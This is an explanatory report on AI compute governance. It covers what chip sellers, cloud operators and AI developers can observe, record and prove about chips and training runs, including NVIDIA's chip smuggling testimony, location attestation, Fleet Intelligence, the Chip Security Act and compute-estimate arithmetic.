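# What chip sellers, cloud operators, AI developers and model API providers can each observe

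## The four parties and the questions an overseer asks

Companies build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, on many thousands of specialised chips, and they need thousands more to run those models for users. Four kinds of company are involved in this work. A chip seller designs the chips and sells them, directly or through server makers and distributors. A cloud operator rents out chips in data centers it owns. An AI developer uses chips to train a model, and a model API provider answers users' queries to that model over the internet. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.) Each of the four holds records that the others lack. A government that wants to know who is building what depends on those records, because little of the work is public.

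### From the chip to the query

The American company NVIDIA designs most data-center AI chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) put its share of that market at over 90%. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. The finished chips are then sold through several channels. In its accounts for fiscal year 2026, NVIDIA counts distributors, server makers, cloud companies, AI model makers and system integrators among its direct customers, and treats indirect customers as a separate group. The company that buys a chip from NVIDIA may therefore not be the one that runs it.

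Most chips end up in a data center, a building that supplies power, cooling and fast connections between machines. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. But the companies that own chips are not always the ones that use them. The clearest examples in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) are OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, which own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud operators.

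The developer uses that hardware for training, the computation that creates a model. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training software runs text or other data through the model, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. It repeats this for weeks or months. Developers usually then refine the model on smaller datasets.

During inference, chips compute an answer to a user's question without changing the model's weights. The company that serves the answer may not have trained the model. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes Microsoft running OpenAI's models on machines over which OpenAI may have no operational control.

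One training run takes far more computation than one answer, but models give so many answers that inference can use more in total. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning work. By Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, inference took a smaller share at OpenAI, a frontier developer, which split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. Estimating the size of OpenAI's largest run from its chip count alone would therefore give far too high a figure.

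### Counting operations

Compute usually means computing power, or the chips that supply it. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, typically an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is the number of operations it can perform per second, and a training run's size is the total number it uses.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, describe two routes to the total. The hardware route multiplies four quantities:

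total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × fraction of the peak achieved × seconds

A cluster of 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, performs about 6 × 10^25 operations if it runs at 40% of that peak for ninety days. The total can also be estimated from the model. For today's language models, the usual rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, so a model with 500 billion weights that learns from 20 trillion tokens also comes to 6 × 10^25. For the first calculation, the owner of the machines knows how many chips a customer held and for how long, but has to measure or guess the fraction of the peak. The second requires the number of weights and tokens, which usually only the developer knows.

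Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its provider must notify the Commission. The run in the example would use six times that amount. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as one sign that a model is general-purpose at all.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) treats rented chips multiplied by rented time as a compute budget, which the customer can divide as it likes. The budget limits the size of any single training run but doesn't show how the customer divided it. Our example customer could have used its 6 × 10^25 operations to train one large model or ten smaller ones, each under the European threshold.

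An overseer also can't tell what a model can do from the size of its training run alone. Erben and colleagues still consider training compute the best proxy for capability available before a model's release, but they concede that the link between the two has weakened. Newer models do additional computation while they answer, and developers increasingly train on material that other models produced, so some of the computation that makes a model capable is now technically inference.

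### Why start with hardware

A regulator could in principle watch any input to a model: data, algorithms, skilled people or chips. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons to choose chips.

Large concentrations of chips are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 NVIDIA H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and it sits in a building that needs permits and a large grid connection. Chips are also excludable, because whoever holds one can deny others its use, and while one customer occupies it nobody else can. A published algorithm or data set has neither property, since anyone can easily copy it. Chips can be counted and have measurable specifications, whereas nobody has a good unit for research talent. The supply chain also runs through so few firms that there are only a few places to look. The paper rates compute "high" on all four counts and gives no other input that score. A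 trained model, which is what regulators ultimately care about, gets "low" for both detectability and quantifiability. These ratings are not based on measurements and reflect the judgement of people who favour the approach, or at least want it explored, but they seem right as a ranking.

The industry's growth has strengthened the point about size. OpenAI's fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to the company's disclosures. The point about counting applies only to people with access to the books or the building, and everybody else has to estimate. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents (a unit that converts every chip into the number of H100s with the same peak speed). As The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* explains, that figure rests on financial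 reports and analysts' estimates. Epoch estimates that Google DeepMind used between about 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. The range is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between its laboratory, its cloud customers and other uses.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that finding a data center does not reveal which models are in it, and that most data centers do plenty of work unrelated to AI. Even at the chip, an observer sees only very low-level instructions, from which it is hard to tell what the job is for. Once a model exists, running a copy may take only a few dozen chips, far too few to stand out.

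Some dangerous models might never need a large cluster. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins better than people can after a training run of fewer than 10^23 operations. They also accept that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for any given level of ability. But they argue that the most capable models will still come from the few companies with the most chips, as long as more compute keeps producing more capable models. This is a fair defence of watching the frontier, but it does much less to address abilities that were at the frontier three years ago and now need much less compute.

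### Who asks, and what they need to know

Three kinds of official have an immediate use for the records. Regulators enforcing a reporting rule need to know whether anyone has trained a model above the threshold without reporting it. Export-control officers, especially in the United States, want to know whether restricted chips, or rented access to them, have reached a buyer who should not have them. After something has gone wrong, investigators may try to trace a harmful output to a particular model. If they succeed, Sastry and colleagues suggest, the company hosting the model could shut it down and help identify who put it there. Forecasters and treaty negotiators would also like the information, but less urgently.

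Public sources take them only part of the way. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used software to extract the dealings of about 9,700 organisations from over 13,000 public documents, and they warn that private deals are missing from the result. For the rest an overseer has to go to the companies, with some version of five questions:

1. Who is acting? (This includes whoever owns or controls the customer.)
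2. Where is the hardware?
3. How much compute is the customer using?
4. What kind of work is it: training, inference, or something other than AI?
5. What can the resulting model do, and what do people use it for?

Few officials need all five answers. An export-control officer can do much of the job knowing only who bought the chips and where they are. A reporting threshold depends on both the amount of compute and the kind of work, because 6 × 10^25 operations of weather simulation trigger no duty under the AI Act. An investigator usually starts with a particular use and traces it back to a person.

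### Observing, recording, reporting and proving

A company that can see something as it happens may not be able to look it up later. If a customer runs a rented cluster at full power for three months, the cloud operator can observe this on its own meters at the time, but nobody can look it up a year later unless the operator stored the readings. Heim and colleagues found that operators already keep many such records for billing, maintenance and fraud detection, so record keeping often means retaining what a company has anyway.

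Reporting is a further step, and often it should not be automatic. Heim and colleagues propose that operators keep much of the data internally and release it in response to a warrant or a suspected violation. Operators would have a standing duty to report only in cases such as very large training runs. This restraint is sensible because a regulator that collected every developer's compute figures would be an obvious target for spies, as Sastry and colleagues point out, and a leak could spread the know-how that the rules were meant to contain.

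A report is only a company's claim, and it may be approximate. European guidelines let developers estimate their training compute from either the hardware or the model, within a 30% margin of error, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Proof requires that an outsider can check the claim without trusting the company that made it. This looks feasible for some facts, since an operator can compare what a customer declared with what the operator's machines did. For others, it was not feasible when Heim and colleagues wrote. They saw no way to confirm which data went into a model without inspecting the customer's code and data, though they hoped this might one day be possible with hardware that keeps a computation secret while confirming some of its properties.

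Erben and colleagues separate checking a declared training run from establishing that there were no undeclared ones. The second is much harder. A developer may log everything it trained and report it honestly, and still be unable to convince a sceptic that the logs are complete.

A common summary of the four positions is that chip sellers see sales but not use, cloud operators see volume but not content, developers know everything but report on themselves, and API providers see queries but not training. The summary is handy, but each part is a factual claim that could be wrong. It mostly covers what companies can observe. Only the part about developers covers reporting, and no part covers what companies record or can prove. The part about cloud operators looks too simple, since Heim and colleagues think operators could often tell large-scale training from inference without reading content.

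The summary also treats the four parties as separate companies, but Cen and colleagues note that one firm often fills several roles. Google designs chips, rents out data centers, trains models and sells access to them. Epoch AI estimates that it held more AI compute at the end of 2025 than any other company.

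## Chip sellers: sales records and checks on where chips are

Chip sellers' sales records are the earliest records an overseer can consult, because chips are sold before a cloud operator or developer has anything to record. They are also the only records that could, in principle, cover everyone. A company or government laboratory that buys servers and installs them in its own building doesn't appear in any cloud operator's accounts, but it still has to get its chips from somewhere, and very few firms design them.

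### The case for watching from the chip

A complete count of chips would help establish that there were no undeclared training runs, the harder problem that Erben and colleagues raised. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how an overseer could register chips early, for instance as they leave the factory, track them, and ask their owners to account for how the chips were used over time. If the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a large training run, there was no undeclared run of that size.

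Suppose a country has 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example and can show what 95,000 of them did for ninety days. The other 5,000 could have performed about 1.5 × 10^25 operations in that time, so the overseer can rule out a run of 6 × 10^25 but not one just above the European threshold. This argument fails if the total is wrong, for example because smugglers have brought in another 20,000 chips. A cloud operator or developer that honestly reports its own hardware can't reveal that mistake.

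Scher and Thiergart would rather count chips than search for hidden data centers. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so a group of small data centers could replace a large, conspicuous one. The chip supply chain is narrow by comparison.

Some supporters of this approach have goals other than treaties. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, mainly want to keep NVIDIA's best chips out of China. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, lead it in the House. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported that researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, have estimated what location checks would cost. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington,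 has published proposals for building such safeguards into chips.

### What a sale leaves on record

A seller's file on a shipment of AI servers will usually contain:

- the model and the quantity
- the serial numbers
- the buyer's name and the delivery address
- the date and the price
- any written promises about resale and use

The seller can use this file to tell an overseer who had the hardware and where it was on the day of delivery. That information may be out of date a week later, and NVIDIA's direct customer may never have been the user.

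Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that the company requires its direct customers to obey export controls but has very little visibility beyond them, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. Each company in the supply chain keeps records only as far as its own buyer, so an investigator tracing one chip from NVIDIA to its user may have to collect records from a server maker, a distributor and a reseller in three different countries.

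Smugglers make use of this. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the chips legally, then relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears, so the last honest seller has an accurate record of a sale to a company that no longer exists. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at once.

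### The Gigabyte servers

On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a data center in Shanghai had installed a server system with 72 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, a generation that the United States does not allow into China. Its reporters had found the serial numbers in Chinese documents. Three days later Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the system, said it had traced those numbers to its shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025.

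Gigabyte did not name the Malaysian customer and said it did not know how the equipment reached Shanghai, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. It believed it had sent the same customer further small shipments after the one Bloomberg traced. Gigabyte requires written assurances against diversion and tells customers not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed entities.

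Once Gigabyte had the serial numbers, it used its records to identify a buyer, so an investigator now knows whom to question. But the records showed only an ordinary sale to Malaysia and could not have alerted Gigabyte a year earlier. The clue came from journalists who read someone else's paperwork.

The system included a rack that Huang had earlier described as too big and heavy to smuggle easily, according to *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China*. One rack would be little help with a frontier model, but there may be many more. Reuters found Chinese central bank records listing up to $270 million of AI computing equipment that companies had used to raise finance, much of it at the same data center. The use of intermediaries is not new. In April 2024 Reuters found that Chinese entities had obtained restricted chips from local resellers, inside servers made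 by Gigabyte, Dell and Super Micro.

### What NVIDIA said it could see

NVIDIA's account of chip diversion and tracking has changed. In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, and that November he told Bloomberg that the company had found none to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that an industry group to which NVIDIA belongs called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. In December 2025 NVIDIA said that its GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip it sells for AI) contain no hardware tracking technology.

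On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling. He maintained that NVIDIA follows the export rules and cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he placed the smuggling "somewhere down the road", with a customer of a customer's customer.

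The hearing also revealed details of NVIDIA's inspections of equipment held by Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of its chips, including at a site in Malaysia. The US government had been investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting the chips to China. Much of the equipment was typically still in boxes, where Huang said it often stays for weeks or months before anyone sets it up. NVIDIA's staff thought Megaspeed didn't want them to look in all the boxes, and in June 2025 NVIDIA put the company on a no-sell list. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said NVIDIA has found no proof that it smuggled anything.

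By the time Huang announced in November 2025 that there was no diversion, NVIDIA had already cut off a large customer whose boxes it could not open. Asked about this, he said NVIDIA's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed diverted chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. That may well be true, but a seller who can't look in the boxes will find no evidence of smuggling whether or not it is happening, so the public learned very little from the statement.

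The no-sell list also had limits. Shipping records that Reuters reviewed show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported NVIDIA hardware between 2024 and 2026, from suppliers that included a unit of Gigabyte. The imports continued well past June 2025, which suggests that NVIDIA's refusal to sell did not stop its products from reaching the subsidiary through other companies.

### How a chip can show where it is

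A location check is an attempt to keep the seller's file current after delivery. A popular proposal uses attestation, in which a chip makes a cryptographically signed statement about its identity or state, and times how long the statement takes to arrive. It works like this:

1. During manufacture, the maker gives the chip a private key, a secret number that should never leave it. Anyone with the matching public key can check the chip's signatures but can't produce them.
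2. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the result.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. Because the number was random, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.
5. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip took 10 milliseconds, the signal covered at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. In general:

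maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The true distance is usually a good deal shorter, since cables take detours and both machines need time to process the message. All of these delays make the chip look further away than it is. A smuggler can slow a reply down but can't make it arrive faster than the signal travels. For example, Shanghai is roughly 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore over fibre. A reply in 10 milliseconds rules Shanghai out. (Radio signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so an overseer worried about a well-equipped government would allow for 1,500 km instead of 1,000.)

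A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be in Shanghai or in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested network. An honest operator therefore needs a landmark nearby to show that its chips are where it says they are. IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would take 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The cost may be lower, because a demonstration on NVIDIA's H100 chips used ordinary servers rented from Google.

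The weakest point of the check is the chip's private key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location. For example, a computer in Malaysia could sign replies for a chip in Shanghai. They think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on them in a treaty. The check already looks useful against resellers moving a few racks, who are much less capable than a state.

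### What Fleet Intelligence measures, and who receives it

NVIDIA offers free monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, to owners and operators of its data-center chips and to tenants of cloud providers. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads measurements without changing anything on the machine. NVIDIA's technical description of the agent (2026) lists power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation and memory for each GPU, along with errors, software versions and network use.

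On Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, the software also performs attestation, either daily or on demand. The chip signs a description of its firmware, and an NVIDIA service compares this with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. The agent can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but Fleet Intelligence does not support attestation for it.

How the tool establishes location is less clear. In December 2025 an NVIDIA official described a feature that would estimate a chip's position from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers, according to TRT World. But NVIDIA's later launch announcement describes only "compute zones", groups of machines enrolled at the same physical or cloud location, and does not mention measuring delays. If the operator assigns machines to zones, the reported location is only as reliable as the operator. An export-control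 officer should want to know which method produced a given report.

The software was optional when NVIDIA first announced it. On 30 November 2026, with Huang due to appear before Congress that week, NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud operators that specialise in AI) outside the United States to install it. The aim is to let the US Commerce Department audit which chips these companies have and where they are. NVIDIA also promised to visit customers after delivery to check that chips remain at their authorised sites, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

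By NVIDIA's count, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement. Epoch AI had put the world's stock at over 15 million H100-equivalents in January, so even if each covered chip had the computing power of three H100s, the share would be about 2%. The new requirement will raise that share, but it applies only to companies that rent chips out. It doesn't cover foreign firms that buy servers for their own use, and covering those buyers was the main reason to monitor chips through the hardware itself.

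Press reports differ on whether NVIDIA receives any of the data. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes the technology site TechCrunch as saying that the tool "does not provide data directly to Nvidia". According to TechSpot, the agent sends its data, including the physical location of GPUs, to a dashboard on NVIDIA's cloud platform.

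NVIDIA's documentation supports TechSpot's account. In the normal setup, the agent streams its measurements to the Fleet Intelligence cloud service, which NVIDIA manages, and the signed evidence goes to NVIDIA's attestation service, so the data does reach NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA also says that it will gather anonymous data about faults across all installations. However, the agent's code is public, and a customer can run it in an offline mode that only writes files to a local disk. The launch announcement describes dashboards and reports for the customer but does not mention access for NVIDIA's export-compliance staff.

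TechCrunch's other claim, that the tool cannot find smuggled stock by itself, is correct. Somebody has to install the agent, and a smuggler won't.

### Backdoors and silent chips

China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could act as backdoors, hidden ways for outsiders to get into a system. NVIDIA denies that its chips have any, and has argued publicly against both backdoors and "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely. Transformer points out that timing a signed reply requires neither and exposes none of the data the chip is processing. Anyone can also inspect the agent's code.

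These answers address the technical objection well. They do less to reassure a foreign customer who doesn't want to report to the US government, because such reporting is the system's purpose. The commercial worry is that buyers will turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. In 2025 those suppliers were still far behind in quality and scale, so the threat was limited, but it would grow if they caught up.

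NVIDIA now requires some customers to use a tracking tool it built, which weakens the industry's claim that tracking might not be feasible. NVIDIA had also privately told Representative Foster that the tracking in his bill was technically feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review story summarised by Newsroom America.

Chips that never report are a more serious problem. A smuggler can leave out the agent, block its connection or keep the machine offline. The usual answer is to compare the chips that report with the seller's list of chips that should. If the seller shipped a thousand chips to a data center in Malaysia and only nine hundred report, inspectors know where to go and which chips to ask to see.

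Treating a chip's silence as a sign of diversion works, but slowly. A chip is also silent when it is broken, switched off or still in its box, and Huang's evidence suggests that new chips can wait in boxes for months. Inspectors would need to allow for such delays before treating silence as suspicious. A smuggler needs only days, and the customer may also have vanished by the time inspectors act. Location checks therefore don't prevent diversion, but they shorten the time before someone notices it, perhaps from a year to a month or two. They also do nothing about chips already in China, unless those chips were on a list before they left.

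### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement. As of early December 2026, it had not passed. Eastland reports that leaders in both chambers had approved attaching it to the final text of the annual defence bill, and that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed, agreed on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

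The Chip Security Act leaves a lot to the Commerce Department. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee approved in March 2026. It gives the department a year from enactment (the original bill allowed 180 days) to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that go abroad. The mechanism can be software, firmware or hardware, but periodic on-site audits also count, so the law could take effect without any use of timed signals. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand. This seems right, and Commerce would do well to require some unannounced visits.

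Two other provisions matter more for what an overseer can observe. Companies would have to tell the department whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs, so the seller or owner would have the burden of explaining the failure. The committee's version would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a central record of the location and end user of every advanced chip exported, combining the separate records of NVIDIA, the server makers and the resellers. This is probably the most useful provision in the bill for getting the complete count that Scher and Thiergart have in mind.

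### What a verified location leaves unknown

Even if an export-control officer knows that a particular chip is in its authorised rack in Malaysia, a Chinese company may be renting it remotely. Renting a chip abroad requires no smuggling, so a location check would show the chip in its authorised place throughout the lease. Congress and the Commerce Department are now dealing with remote access separately, Commerce through a rule of November 2026.

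A chip's location also doesn't show what the chip is being used for. Scher and Thiergart treat finding chips and checking what they are doing as separate tasks, and they consider the second much harder.

But the seller can sometimes see how its chips are used. When a customer runs Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's servers receive a continuous record of how hard each chip is working, how much power it draws and how much traffic passes over the network. At least for these customers, NVIDIA can see more about how chips are used than people usually assume, though it often knows less about sales than they assume because it may not know who finally bought the chip. Cloud operators have much more data, but they also face the question of whether such measurements are enough to recognise a training run.

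## Cloud operators: who rents, how much and for how long

A location check can confirm that a chip is in its authorised rack in Malaysia. The cloud operator that owns the rack also knows who is renting it, because it bills them. Cloud operators monitor their hardware continuously to keep it working, so they can notice a very large job while it is still running, whereas a chip seller usually learns of a problem months later, if at all.

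### The operator as intermediary

Heim and colleagues argue that governments should make use of this position. Airlines already check passengers' identities and record who flew, and banks watch for suspicious transfers. Heim and colleagues want cloud operators to do something similar for frontier AI. Otherwise, they argue, governments must rely largely on what developers report about themselves, and developers have growing incentives to obscure the facts.

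Cloud operators are convenient to regulate because each one typically serves several developers, and far fewer companies can host frontier training than can run a bank. An operator can also identify its largest customers from billing records before examining anyone's workloads. Very few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model, so the operator can leave individuals and small companies alone. If it finds a violation, it can reduce or cut off the customer's access, which a chip seller can't do once the chips have shipped. Heim and colleagues therefore consider regulation through the cloud more precise than export controls on chips.

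### Five classes of record

Heim and colleagues sort the information an operator might have into five classes. In the table below, a node is a single machine, usually with several AI chips, and a cluster is a group of linked nodes.

| Class of record | Examples | Do operators normally collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it | Who is acting |
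| Billing | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all | How much compute, and roughly what kind of work |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between nodes | Yes | Yes, but usually with a loss of performance | How much compute, and what kind of work |
| Node measurements | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Yes, but usually with a loss of performance | How much compute, and what kind of work |
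| Code and data | Programs, training data, settings | No | Unclear | What went into the model and how the developer tested it |

The identity records are weak for ordinary accounts. Under the customer agreement of AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, anyone can open an account with a valid email address and form of payment. A customer that wants tens of thousands of chips has to negotiate a contract, so the operator learns more about that customer. The *Master Services Agreement* between OpenAI and the neocloud CoreWeave, which CoreWeave filed with the US securities regulator in 2025, gives the legal name and San Francisco address of the OpenAI company involved.

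A customer's legal name doesn't show who controls it. For the largest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest the stricter checks that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. The customer may also be serving users of its own. AWS holds the account holder responsible for whatever its end users do, and normally has no dealings with them. An operator may therefore not know who the real user is, much as a chip seller may not know the final buyer.

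Billing records are much more reliable, since a customer has to tell the operator what hardware it wants in order to get it. A customer that asks for tens of thousands of AI chips with very fast connections between them probably intends to train a large model. The customer can't easily falsify this record, but it can split the order among several accounts under different names. The operator will then have an accurate bill for each account but won't know that one company is behind them all unless its identity checks connect them.

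A customer can distort the cluster and node measurements by changing how its software runs, for example by leaving chips partly idle. This wastes hardware the customer is paying for, and Heim and colleagues suggest that many such disguises would be too expensive in a training run costing tens of millions of dollars.

Operators generally promise not to look at customers' code and data. AWS says it will not access or use a customer's content except as necessary to provide or maintain its services, or to comply with the law. CoreWeave's contract with Meta contains a similar promise. Its contract with OpenAI is stricter. CoreWeave may access OpenAI's data only where a law or a binding legal demand requires it, and has no "obligation (or right)" to examine the data to find out whether particular legal requirements apply. It must also follow a zero-retention policy, subject to the law, so an investigator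 who arrives after a job has finished is unlikely to find a copy of OpenAI's data at CoreWeave.

These are promises about conduct, and they don't establish that an operator is technically unable to read the content. (Confidential computing, which keeps code and data unreadable even to the machine's owner, could make it unable to.)

### How well the evidence has aged

Heim and colleagues based their account partly on the privacy policies of six companies: AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud, CoreWeave, Lambda Labs and FluidStack. They also interviewed six commercial operators, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024. The industry has grown a great deal since then, and the largest customers' contracts have become much bigger, so the findings may no longer hold.

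Heim and colleagues' claims about identity, billing, and code and data hold up well. AWS's agreement, last updated in June 2026, still separates account information, which AWS may use under its privacy notice, from customer content. CoreWeave's *Privacy Policy* excludes data that it processes on a customer's behalf, as did the 2022 version, on which Heim and colleagues relied. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI also confirms their account of billing records, since an order form specifies the type and quantity of machines that OpenAI reserves.

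Google Cloud's August 2023 privacy notice lists account details, payments, configurations and technical details of usage, and excludes customer data. It predates the interviews, so it supports what the paper says about Google at the time but is not evidence of current practice.

There is less public evidence about measurements of clusters and nodes. Customer agreements mostly cover who may see what, and rarely list the readings an operator takes from its power supply or network. The paper's evidence on these measurements comes from the six interviews and from some published research in which Google, Microsoft and Alibaba described how they analyse the workloads on their own clusters. Operators probably still take such measurements, since they need them to find faulty machines. Heim and colleagues say only that operators keep records for as long as their business or the law requires. Year-old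 power readings may be of no use for maintenance, so operators may not keep them that long.

### What the operator rents out

A cloud operator can observe more about a customer's work when it runs more of the computer for them. It learns most from a managed AI service, such as Amazon's SageMaker, in which the customer supplies a program and data and the operator manages the machines. To start a training job on SageMaker, a customer sends a request that labels it as a training job and specifies the type and number of machines and a maximum running time. Amazon therefore learns the customer's stated purpose from the request, without having to analyze power readings.

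According to AWS's *Data Privacy in Amazon SageMaker AI*, the service also collects aggregate information about errors and about the software libraries used in training, such as those that spread a job over many machines. Customers can opt out for each job, and collection is off by default for jobs started from the web console, so an overseer couldn't rely on it to catch someone who wanted to avoid attention.

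With a virtual machine, the customer chooses its own software, but the operator runs a hypervisor beneath it, which divides the physical machine and keeps customers apart. Through the hypervisor, the operator may be able to measure how hard the hardware is working, but nobody has to tell the operator what the job is for.

A customer can also rent whole machines without the operator's software on them, known as bare metal. The operator still controls the network and supplies the electricity, so it can measure traffic between machines and power draw. But it is difficult for the operator to collect measurements from inside the chips unless the customer cooperates.

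CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI is for bare metal, which limits what CoreWeave can measure about one of the customers an overseer would most like to watch. Other leading developers may well prefer the same arrangement, since they can run their own software and have valuable secrets to protect.

A cloud operator can observe least when the tenant owns the chips and rents only space, power and cooling. The operator has a lease and an electricity meter, so it can estimate the number of chips from the power draw, but it has no hardware order to check the estimate against and normally no access to the machines. Microsoft (2025) described a similar limit for software, saying that it can't see how customers use its products on their own servers. For chips that tenants own, an overseer would probably learn more from the chip seller's delivery records and location checks than from the operator.

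### From a bill to a number of operations

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer has used. Heim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of estimate. An operator can make a theoretical estimate from its billing records and an assumed utilisation, using the same hardware formula as before. An empirical estimate uses measurements of the hardware.

Suppose an operator wants to know how many H100s a customer would need to perform 10^26 operations in ninety days. (This was the reporting threshold for a training run in a US executive order of 2023, since revoked.) An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on the 16-bit numbers commonly used in training. If it achieves 34% of that speed, then over ninety days, or 7,776,000 seconds, it performs:

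989 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.61 × 10^21 operations

The customer therefore needs:

10^26 ÷ (2.61 × 10^21) ≈ 38,000 chips

Heim and colleagues estimate that around 60,000 H100s would be needed to perform the same 10^26 operations in ninety days at 34% utilisation. They do not state the peak speed they used. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, 60,000 chips would perform about 1.57 × 10^26 operations in ninety days, reaching 10^26 after about 57 days. Their figure would require either a peak of only about 630 trillion operations per second or a utilisation of about 22%.

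The gap of 22,000 chips would matter because an operator that investigated only customers with at least 60,000 H100s would ignore one with 45,000, even though that customer could pass the threshold in about 76 days.

The number format makes an even larger difference. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which some developers use for much of their training. At the same utilisation, a customer using only 8-bit numbers would need only about 19,000 chips. The bill doesn't show which format the customer used, so a regulator that wants comparable figures from different operators has to tell them what speed to assume.

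### Why the result is an upper bound

The bill doesn't show how the customer divided the compute. It also covers failed runs and idle chip time, so the largest single training run may have used far fewer operations than the billed chip time would allow.

Even as an upper bound, the figure depends on the assumed utilisation. A developer with better-than-average software might achieve 45% instead of 34%, and the same chips would then perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. To get a ceiling that nobody could exceed, the operator would have to assume 100%, which gives a safe but not very informative bound of about 2.9 × 10^26 for 16-bit work. The bound also covers only machines the operator owns, and a customer could be running part of the same job at another cloud.

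Measurements can make the estimate more accurate. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they have executed, and an operator with access to those counters needs to assume much less about utilisation. Operators often lack this access on bare metal, but they can use power draw instead. Because power doesn't rise in proportion to the work done, they first have to calibrate the readings for each type of machine.

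Machines that exchange a lot of data are probably working on the same job, even if the operator can't tell what the job is. If the customer's 38,000 chips form four equal groups and no data passes between the groups during the ninety days, no single run can have used more than a quarter of the total. Heim and colleagues still treat measured totals as upper bounds, because some of the operations may have been unrelated to the job.

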